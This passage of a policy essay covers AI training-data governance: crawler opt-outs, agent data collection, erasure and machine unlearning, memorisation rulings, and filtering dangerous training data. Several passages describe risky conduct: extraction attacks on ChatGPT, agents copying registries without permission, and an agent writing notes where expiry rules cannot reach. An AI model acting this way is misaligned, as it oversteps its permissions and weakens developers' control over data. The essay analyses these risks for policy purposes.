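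If developers don't ask for consent, people need some way to refuse. The oldest tool, dating from 1994, is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Following it is voluntary, and it covers only who may fetch a page, not what they do with it afterwards. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data therefore depends on companies running separate crawlers for each. Since 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing a vocabulary for stating preferences about each use separately.

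Website owners have used the old robots.txt tool heavily. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three large public training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt files fully restricted more than 5% of all the text in C4, one of those datasets, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, but crawlers can't easily read them.

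Compliance appears to have worsened as restrictions spread. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in 3.3% of requests in late 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from concern about scraping, but academic work is consistent with its figures. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that bots obeyed strict instructions less often than lenient ones, and that some AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

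The EDPB's draft would give these signals more legal weight. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft advises developers to avoid sites whose owners object through robots.txt, the newer ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that a file written for robots is a poor guide to a person's wishes. Zyte sells scraping services and has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about this, because a forum's owner can welcome crawlers while its members object. The draft partly addresses this problem by also asking developers to let individuals opt out before collection.

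Opt-out signals should still work fairly well for more general systems. A developer can build a check for the signal into the tool that downloads pages, so that an agent can't fetch a blocked page however valuable it rates the page. The check fails when another site has copied the page without the signal, and it doesn't cover information that a system infers.

### Data that a system chooses while it works

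A developer that relies on legitimate interest must assess it before processing begins. This is manageable when engineers draw up a list of sites, but an agent may not identify the data it needs until halfway through a task.

The EDPB's draft describes a milder version of this problem. An untargeted crawler follows every link it finds, so a short list of addresses can grow to cover a large part of the web, and the controller may know little about what it has collected. An agent adds judgement, which could make matters better or worse. Unlike a crawler, a capable agent can tell a patient's blog from a medical textbook, and it could also decide that the textbook is enough. Minimisation might then work better than it ever has, since the agent could consider whether each page is necessary, which no human team would have time to do.

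For that to happen, the agent has to apply the rule even when it isn't being monitored, and the developer has to be able to show that it did. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests how often agents break EU law, including the GDPR's principles. Such tests are a reasonable start, but an agent can only judge whether data is necessary for the purpose it was given, and a purpose as broad as "find whatever would improve the next model" would justify nearly any use of data.

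In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to cover open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than a task requires. It said organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with the data. The Council of Europe, a human-rights body separate from the EU, has drafted privacy guidelines that cover chatbot memory and agents, and planned to adopt them in November 2026, according to Rijo.

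A practical rule would require an assessment for each type of task instead of each page. Before releasing an agent, the developer would state which kinds of personal data it may collect for which kinds of task, and the agent would have to stop and ask a person before collecting anything else. This would still require an assessment before any data is collected. But it would slow the agent down, and developers would be tempted to define the permitted kinds very broadly.

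### Facts that nobody supplied

Besides finding existing data, a capable system can infer new facts about people. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by several hundred Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and place of residence. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One commenter had complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and the model named the city, which the commenter had not meant to disclose.

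The law covers much of this. Information about an identifiable person is personal data even if a machine inferred it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a spouse's name that implies a sexual orientation, gets the same protection as the sensitive fact. The EDPB's draft on scraping warns that models may infer more about people from training data about them and others. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that the EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation treat the possibility of inference as a sign that data may still be personal.

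These principles become hard to apply to a sufficiently capable system. If it can infer a person's home town from a complaint about traffic and an illness from a shopping list, almost any personal data is potentially sensitive, and requiring special treatment for all of it would be unworkable. Regulators could instead apply the strict rules when the system draws a sensitive inference, or when a company sets out to obtain one. That would be easier to administer, but the rules would no longer aim to prevent the inference.

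A patient can consent to some inferences, such as an estimate of her risk of kidney failure based on her records. She knows the question, the data and the likely uses of the answer, so her consent is specific and informed. But she can't give informed consent to "anything the system may conclude", because neither she nor the developer knows what that includes. Asking her after the system has reached a conclusion is too late, because the processing has already happened and the request itself may tell her something she would have preferred not to know.

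She also can't consent for anybody else. If her records show an inherited disease, the system can infer that her brother may have it too. The developer might not know that he exists until the system infers it, and would have to identify him before asking for his consent. For people like him, the useful protection is a limit on use that doesn't depend on consent, such as a ban on storing the inference, passing it on or making decisions with it.

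### Permission to use the hospital records

The hospitals' patients gave their details to get treatment. The hospitals then licensed the records for medical research, which the GDPR treats as compatible with the original purpose if the required safeguards are in place. Because health data is sensitive, the hospitals would also need one of the law's special justifications for using it. Up to this point, the case is much like an ordinary research project.

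The successor is harder to justify. If it does only medical research, the developer can plausibly say that training it falls within the licence. If the developer also sells it as a general assistant that writes advertisements and plans holidays, "medical research" no longer describes what the patients' data helped to build. The developer might answer that it trained the successor only on synthetic cases, which describe no real person. That may be enough under data-protection law if no one can link a case to a patient, but the developer still used the real files to create the cases, and the purpose rules apply to that step.

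Cornelißen describes another of the Council's proposals, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind it. The hospitals hold the key to the coded names, so the developer could argue that much of the GDPR doesn't apply to its copy. But once its agents retrieve data from the rare-disease registries, a system that can match a diagnosis, an age and a region across the two collections may be able to name a patient without the key. The developer would then acquire a full set of duties in the middle of a task, perhaps without any employee noticing. It could reduce that risk by never giving any one system access to both collections.

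The registry data has a simpler problem because the Council's exception for sensitive data covers material that turns up incidentally, and these agents went looking for patients with rare diseases. The developer can't fairly call the collection incidental on the grounds that no engineer picked the sites, since it had told the system to fill the gap.

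## Deleting data that a system has already learned from

If the developer had no right to copy the rare-disease registries, the patients listed in them can demand that it delete their data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure when an organisation processed their data unlawfully or no longer needs it, and when they withdraw the consent it relied on or successfully object to the processing. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse in some cases, such as when another law obliges it to keep the data or when erasure would seriously impair scientific research.

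To delete a person's data from a database, a clerk simply finds the rows about that person and deletes them, and later searches return nothing. A developer that has already trained a model on those rows also has to look for the data outside the database.

### Where the data persists

Stored files are the easiest to delete. They include the training set, its backups and any index that the system searches while running. Deletion means finding and erasing every copy, and the main obstacles are poor records and conflicting duties. In May 2025, for instance, the US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until that September.

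A model's parameters hold no separate entry for each person, so deleting a person's record from a model has to mean producing a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that record.

An agent's memory usually consists of written notes that a developer can erase, but many of these notes paraphrase the original data, which makes them harder to find. Suppose the hospitals' research system noted that the northern clinic's kidney files include family history. A search for a patient's name wouldn't find that note, even if the system had based it on her file. The developer would need a log of which files the system had open when it wrote each note.

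Data can also survive in models that developers train on another model's output. Deleting a record then means finding the synthetic examples that drew on it and dealing with every model that learned from them, including other companies' models. The GDPR requires a controller to tell anyone who received the personal data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But if the synthetic examples don't identify anyone, the developer may not have passed on any personal data.

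### Whether a model contains what it learned from

The right to erasure covers a model's parameters only if they contain personal data. Much of the dispute over whether they do is about memorisation, in which a model learns particular training material closely enough to reproduce it. Researchers demonstrate memorisation by prompting the model until it produces the material, a method called extraction.

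In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200, mainly by telling it to repeat one word forever. Models memorise some texts much more than others. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a collection of books. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly when given an excerpt. It had not memorised most of the other books.

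Extraction also depends on how many times someone tries, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. If one attempt has probability p of producing a passage, the probability of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A passage with a 1% chance per attempt would appear at least once in 176 attempts about 83% of the time. Someone who tried only once would probably conclude that the model didn't contain it.

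Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about this in copyright cases decided within a week of each other in November 2025. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, which left the question of whether the model was an "infringing copy". The judge decided it wasn't, because it "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* reports. She relied partly on expert evidence about size. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) gives figures of about 220 terabytes of training images and 3.44 gigabytes of weights, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1.

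In the Munich case, GEMA, a German collecting society, accused OpenAI of copying song lyrics. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court treated memorisation in the model as an act of reproduction. The court's main evidence was that simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", produced the lyrics.

The same Munich chamber extended this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. Suno argued that its parameters couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that GEMA was claiming only six songs. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail but still contains the recording. GEMA had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times. The court accepted one matching output per song as proof, because repeating a prompt doesn't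 steer a model towards a particular answer.

The court's reply to Suno also shows the limits of the size comparison in London, since a model far too small to store every image could still store a few. However, the two courts may disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they had different evidence. Nobody showed the London court near-identical outputs from simple prompts, as Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* points out. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect copyright law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a work only if someone can extract it in a straightforward way. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has previously represented AI companies, including Stability AI.

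Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that a minority of scholars think memorisation isn't reproduction, because nobody can identify a particular work within the parameters. This is a better objection to a duty to delete than to liability. A court can stop a company from offering a model without knowing which parameters hold a song, but the company would need to know that to remove the song. The Munich court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

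None of these rulings is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Suno can appeal too. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gave November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

Data protection needs separate treatment because a model can reveal a patient's diagnosis without reproducing a sentence from her file. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, so people's rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board rejected such a general exemption in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It treats a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and that ordinary queries would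 reveal such data. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB's test is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper predict for copyright. A passage that takes thousands of attempts to extract isn't straightforward to obtain, but an insurer with a financial motive might make them. A model could therefore contain personal data about a patient even if, for copyright purposes, it contains no copy of the patient's medical file.

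### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can avoid having to locate a record in a model by ordering the company to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has done this in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. According to the EDPB's opinion, European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model if erasing part of the dataset isn't possible and the order is proportionate.

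Destroying a model doesn't require understanding how it stores information, and it stops a company from profiting from data that it took unlawfully. It's easiest to justify when the model has one purpose and depended heavily on the unlawful data. Destroying a general model at one person's request would be hard to justify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls this an extreme reading of Article 17, since the model also learned from thousands or millions of other people.

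The remedy would be harder to use on more capable systems. If hospitals, banks and schools all depended on one general system, a judge would have to weigh the harm of switching it off against the harm to the people whose data it used. Destroying the system would also leave its successors running unless the order covered them. The FTC's order against Everalbum covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data. A regulator could argue that such wording includes a successor trained on synthetic cases, but the developer would reply that the successor never received the data.

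### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular data at less cost than destroying the model and starting again.

Retraining from scratch is the standard by which researchers judge other methods. The developer deletes the record from the dataset and trains a new model on the rest. The record can't have influenced the new parameters, because the training never used it. But each deletion requires a full training run, which is prohibitively expensive for a leading model. Handling requests in batches reduces the number of runs but makes people wait.

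Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper arrangement in 2019, usually called sharded training:

1. The developer divides the training data into S equal parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, it removes the record from its shard and retrains only that shard's model.

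With S shards, deleting one record therefore means repeating about 1/S of the training, or 5% with 20 shards. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together. If K records fall into shards at random, the developer should expect to repeat a share of 1 − (1 − 1/S)<sup>K</sup> of the training. With 20 shards, that is about 40% for ten requests and 92% for fifty.

Sharding also makes the system perform worse, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Voting suits a program that labels pictures as cats or dogs, but it's much less clear how 20 models would vote on the next paragraph of an essay. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer has to build this structure in from the start. It can't be added later to a model such as the largest Llama 3, which Meta trained in the ordinary way.

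Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters. One approach uses the same quantities as the influence function described earlier: removing example z from a dataset of n examples should move the parameters by about

(1/n) H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

In the earlier one-parameter example, that means moving the parameter by −0.00025. The developer makes this change directly and may add random noise to hide the remaining error. For some simple models, researchers can prove that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all these methods were designed for models that sort things into fixed categories, and that they are not easy to apply to generative AI.

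Most "unlearning" in language models is suppression. The developer either trains the model further, penalising it for producing the unwanted material while trying to preserve its other abilities, or leaves the model unchanged and filters its output. These methods take less computation than retraining and can target a whole subject, but they don't guarantee that the information has gone. Bogen and colleagues think such methods have more in common with alignment, the effort to make a model behave as intended, than with forgetting.

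### How often the knowledge comes back

A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the information, or may still contain it but no longer output it. Researchers can often tell which by trying to recover it.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from language models. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest, which the models couldn't deduce from the retrained ones. Accuracy on these remaining facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than deleted it.

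Knowledge can even return by accident. In a paper presented in 2025, Zhang and colleagues rounded models' parameters to four bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Before rounding, models put through unlearning designed to preserve their usefulness kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding, they had 83%. The unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding reversed much of it. Also in 2025, Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods with no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning.

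Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative comparison, although they used image classifiers rather than language models. After unlearning, a model's accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Further training on only the remaining images raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at about 50% after the same further training, so the first model must have retained information about those images.

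These tests matter most for models whose parameters anyone can download. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't round its parameters or freely retrain it, but the developer may do both when updating the product, and so restore information it had promised to remove.

One encouraging result comes from Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed an ability in a model, then trained a partly scrambled copy to imitate the suppressed model's output. The copy learned the permitted behaviour but mostly not the suppressed ability. In their tests, it resisted relearning that ability about as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. However, they removed broad abilities such as arithmetic, which is a different task from removing one patient's file. Their method also depends on the copy not picking up anything unwanted from the suppressed model, and the experiments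 on subliminal learning give some reason to check that.

### Systems that infer, keep learning or choose what to keep

Even perfect removal may not stop a capable model from producing the deleted fact. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer that retrains a model without a person's records but keeps those of similar people. A user then supplies the person's address and some demographic details, and the model correctly infers something about her health. Their paper discusses a similar case with images, in which the model CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its only training pictures of the character came from personal photographs.

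This undermines the usual way of checking a deletion. If a model states the patient's diagnosis after the developer claims to have removed her file, the deletion may have failed, or the model may have inferred the diagnosis from other data. An inspector could compare the model with one trained without the file, but building that second model costs as much as the retraining the developer wanted to avoid. As systems get better at inference, a correct answer will become weaker evidence that they retain the deleted data.

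A system that keeps learning after release has no finished dataset to retrain on. To remove a record exactly, the developer would have to return to a version saved before the system saw it and replay everything else the system has learned from since. If the system has been learning for a year and the record entered at a random time, that means replaying six months on average. With nine such records, the average rises to about 90% of the year.

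The replay wouldn't be accurate either. Suppose the system learned something from a patient in March and used it to advise a doctor in April, and the doctor's reply became new training data. Without the patient, the system might have given different advice and the doctor might have replied differently. Ordinary retraining removes a record from a fixed collection, but here the record influenced data that was added later.

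Developers can avoid much of this by keeping what the system learns from each person in a separate add-on and leaving the shared parameters alone until the next scheduled training run. They could then delete what it learned from someone by discarding that person's add-on. This is essentially sharding by person, and it has a similar drawback, because the system couldn't use what one doctor taught it to help another until the developer had reviewed that material. If a system needed to combine everyone's experience immediately, its developer would have to give up either some of its learning or reliable deletion.

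Hatta worries about a system that decides what to retain by its own criteria. The most likely early version is a mundane one, in which an agent keeps detailed notes because they help it get the results its instructions reward, and nobody has told it when to discard them. The developer can give the stored notes expiry dates that the agent can't change. That fails if the agent also writes to places the expiry rule doesn't cover, such as code comments or the synthetic examples it prepares for a successor. A capable agent might do so without intending to evade the rule, because a future version would perform better with the information. The developer would need to apply retention rules everywhere the agent can write, not just to the store labelled "memory".

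### Storage, output or use

A duty to delete could apply to what a company stores, what its system outputs, or what anyone does with the information. European law already uses more than one of these. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from the results of searches for a Spanish man's name, although the newspaper page they led to could stay online. This made the information harder for strangers to find.

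Copyright law may be heading the same way for chatbots. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to the Court's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks that the law generally permits training on protected works, and that infringement depends largely on whether the chatbot got past barriers such as paywalls and whether its answer recognisably reuses the publisher's wording. He would hold the provider liable if such reuse was inherent in its business model or if the provider hadn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. The judges don't have to follow his advice, and in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) he calls some of his views on the hypothetical parts of the case provisional.

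An output duty applies equally to remembered and inferred facts, and an inspector can test it without opening the model. But a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the company must keep the name that the person wanted deleted. Filters are also crude. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as a convicted criminal. This also kept anyone else called Brian Hood out of its answers. And a filter on a company's website does not affect downloaded copies of the model.

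Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich ruling against OpenAI, proposes requiring providers to install reasonable safeguards and placing most of the blame on users who deliberately elicit protected text. That may be fair for song lyrics, but it's much less adequate for a medical record, because the patient loses her privacy no matter who typed the prompt, and she can rarely find that person.

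Rules on use would forbid acting on the information, for instance by refusing someone insurance because of an illness that a model had inferred. They apply even when the system never displays the information, such as when an agent uses it to rank applicants. They are also the hardest to enforce, because the person affected may never learn that the system used the information.

For general systems, it seems best to vary the duty to delete according to the form the data takes. A company can be required to delete files and agents' notes completely, since it can identify and erase them at reasonable cost. For parameters, the company could exclude the record from all future training, prevent the current model from revealing it, and retrain early if tests show that people can still extract it. Otherwise, it could wait for the next version, which would usually take only months because developers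 replace their models often. Inferences need limits on their use, because a system can still make them after the source is deleted. This arrangement gives people less than the complete erasure that a database allows, but a company could comply with it. It would stop working for a system that never had a next version and kept everything it learned in its shared parameters.

### Erasing a patient from the hospital records

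Suppose a patient with the rare kidney disease asks to have her data erased. The hospital may have to keep her medical file for legal reasons, but she can still object to the developer's use of it. If the objection succeeds, the developer deletes its copy of the file and any notes that mention her code, but this doesn't change the synthetic cases or the successor.

With a log, the developer could find every case that the research system wrote while her file was open. Suppose there are 300. If the successor's training hasn't begun, the developer can delete them with little work. It also has to erase her entries in the log, but only after using them to trace the cases, because it would have no other way to find them.

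The patient may have no legal right to have the cases deleted if nobody can link them to her. But there are only forty known patients, so a case that combines her age, region and unusual test results might identify her. The developer would therefore have to check each case.

Once the successor has finished training, deleting the 300 cases affects only future models. The developer could test whether prompts make the successor reveal her details and suppress them if they do. It could also retrain the successor without the cases, but removing a fortieth of the evidence on a rare disease might make its advice worse for the other 39 patients. The research exception in Article 17 exists partly for this kind of conflict, but it helps the developer less if the successor is also a commercial assistant.

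The registry patients have a stronger claim, because the developer never had permission to take their data. A regulator could order the developer to delete the copied files and every synthetic case based on them, and might consider ordering it to retrain the successor. The developer's agents didn't record which registry entries shaped which cases, so the developer would have to discard the whole batch of synthetic cases.

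## Withholding data to limit what a system can do

Removing knowledge from a trained model is unreliable, so some researchers want developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The aim is to protect the public from what the finished system could do, whereas rules on consent, copyright and erasure protect the people who created the data or are described in it.

Withholding data to limit what a system can do can conflict with the aims of conventional data governance. A developer might have good reason not to train on a virologist's results even if she published them willingly and every permission was in order. California's AB 2013 and Article 53 of the EU AI Act promote openness, but a detailed public list of the material that a developer had considered too dangerous would help anyone looking for it. A medical system's data might also fail the completeness standard in Article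 10 of the AI Act if the developer had removed most of virology.

### Frontier data governance

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024; revised June 2025) calls this approach "frontier data governance". Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The term covers "the policies, practices and mechanisms that monitor, regulate, and control data" throughout AI development to reduce risk. Read literally, this definition includes privacy law, but the paper is mainly about stopping models from acquiring specific dangerous abilities.

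Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that data is hard to control. It is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a dataset doesn't leave less for others. Once data is online, it is hard to keep people from using it, and copying it costs almost nothing. Data is also easy to hide, since a dataset can travel on a hard drive, and easy to tamper with, since an attacker can plant harmful text on sites that developers scrape. The paper makes five main proposals, each aimed at one of these difficulties.

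| Proposal | What it would require | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | Data producers mark dangerous documents with a unique code, and developers exclude any document that contains one | Easy to copy |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers automatically remove harmful material before training, using criteria from a government agency | Open to tampering |
| Mandatory reporting | Data vendors and larger developers disclose their datasets to a government auditor | Hard to exclude people from |
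| Dataset security | Developers and vendors protect datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect model weights | Non-rival |
| Checks on vendors' customers | Vendors verify and record who is buying significant datasets | Easy to hide |

A canary token is a random string of characters that a laboratory adds to a sensitive document it publishes and registers with a regulator. The regulator privately passes the string to developers, who search their training data for it and drop every document that contains it. The search takes little computation and catches exact copies on other sites, but it misses copies from which someone has deleted the string and summaries by AI agents that left it out as meaningless. The laboratory also has to cooperate, and the regulator has to guard its register, because anyone who obtained it could use it to find the most dangerous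 documents on the web.

Mandatory reporting would add the most to current law. An auditor could search the datasets directly for a particular file without exposing the developer's trade secrets, but would see only what the developer hands over.

Customer checks, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities, suit data that somebody sells. In the hospital example, the hospitals already know which developer licensed their records, but the agents that copied the rare-disease registries never bought anything, so no vendor would have checked them.

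### Computing power as a control point

Many proposals for restraining AI focus on computing power, or compute, because it has few of these difficulties. Training a leading model takes very many specialised chips, which a government can find, count and refuse to supply. However, Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy* that compute shows that training occurred, but not what data was used.

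Singhal therefore wants regulators to set rules in advance on which data developers may train on, and to monitor compute to detect large training runs. For evidence about the data that doesn't depend on the developer's word, they would use canary tokens and dataset inference, a statistical test of whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. A breach in a large training run would be a matter for national oversight and licensing. Singhal accepts that neither kind of evidence proves compliance.

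This combination is sensible for large training runs, but it would miss most fine-tuning, which needs little compute and can change a model a great deal. Singhal cites a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a narrow dataset of insecure code. A regulator watching data centres would have had no reason to notice the fine-tuning, but the model then gave malicious advice in response to unrelated questions.

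### The argument for withholding

The case for keeping dangerous data out of training has three premises:

1. A dangerous ability depends on particular data.
2. Developers can identify that data before training.
3. The system can't get the data, or an adequate substitute, in some other way.
4. So withholding the data prevents the ability.

Researchers have tested the dependence on data most directly, by training models that differ only in what they read.

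### Experiments with filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, aiming to keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with questions on related but harmless biology to avoid creating a hazard themselves.

Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9% to about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

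The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge. Filtering worked less well on multiple-choice questions, where a safeguard added after training did better. But multiple choice is a poor test of ignorance. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of this test, and O'Brien and colleagues had to discard questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

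The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the withheld subject. This test matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the main rival safeguard, but it didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of the withheld subject.

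Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow. They could train only small models, which have no dangerous abilities to remove, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving related subjects such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For some models, they removed every document that a classifier had marked as medical from the training data, and for others they removed only the medical words and phrases in those documents.

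Removing words and phrases worked much better than removing whole documents. At the largest size, the model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for removing whole documents. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with little or no loss in other subjects. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model.

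These results are strong for factual knowledge, but they don't show that filtering can change a model's behaviour or goals. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to prompt into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn from text throughout the training data.

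### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to classify than biology because it depends partly on facts and partly on ordinary programming skill put to bad use. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a rare comparison of a leading model with and without the relevant data.

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

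Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts had a real effect, since the released model failed about twice as many tasks as the uncut one. But it still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 for the uncut model. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently didn't depend on the data that Moonshot removed. K3 was also already capable at hacking. On a different test, NIST, the US standards agency, found that K3 outperformed the open-weight model that had been the most capable at cyber tasks in June.

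This was a less thorough test of withholding than the one by O'Brien and colleagues. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. A developer that filtered its training data from the beginning might do better. It would still have to decide how much ordinary programming data to remove. Someone who can find and fix a flaw already knows much of what an attacker needs, but removing too much would leave the model bad at coding, and Moonshot wasn't willing to release a model like that.

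### Finding the right data

A developer can withhold only the data it can identify. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added errors to its decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing anything that looked remotely medical, but this made the models worse at everything else.

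Their labels also came from AI models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer building the most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. It could use its previous model, but that model might recognise a textbook on a dangerous subject and still miss a result whose potential for misuse only a better scientist would see.

A classifier looks for text about a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches a model an ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Attribution methods could in principle find the passages that contribute most to an ability, but a filter that relied on them would repeat their errors on large models.

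Somebody also has to decide which data to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing test to define their target, but a regulator couldn't. Knowledge of how a disease spreads helps both a doctor planning a vaccination campaign and someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Rathi and Radford's medical filter would make the hospitals' research system useless, and they accept that filtering is imprecise for subjects with both good and bad uses.

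Outsiders know little about how developers make these choices. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Some filters still serve mainly the older aims of data governance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the model's training data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future.

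### Graded access to biological data

Governments could restrict access to dangerous data at the source instead of asking every developer to filter it out. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose this for new pathogen data in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Each higher level contains data that could teach a model more dangerous things, and level 4 is for data on changes that would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms.

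Controls become stricter at each level. They could include identity checks, logs of who used the data, limits on downloads, and decoy records that reveal an intruder. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that had passed a check. A model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay there. Health researchers already use such environments, including OpenSAFELY in England, though not for large-scale AI training.

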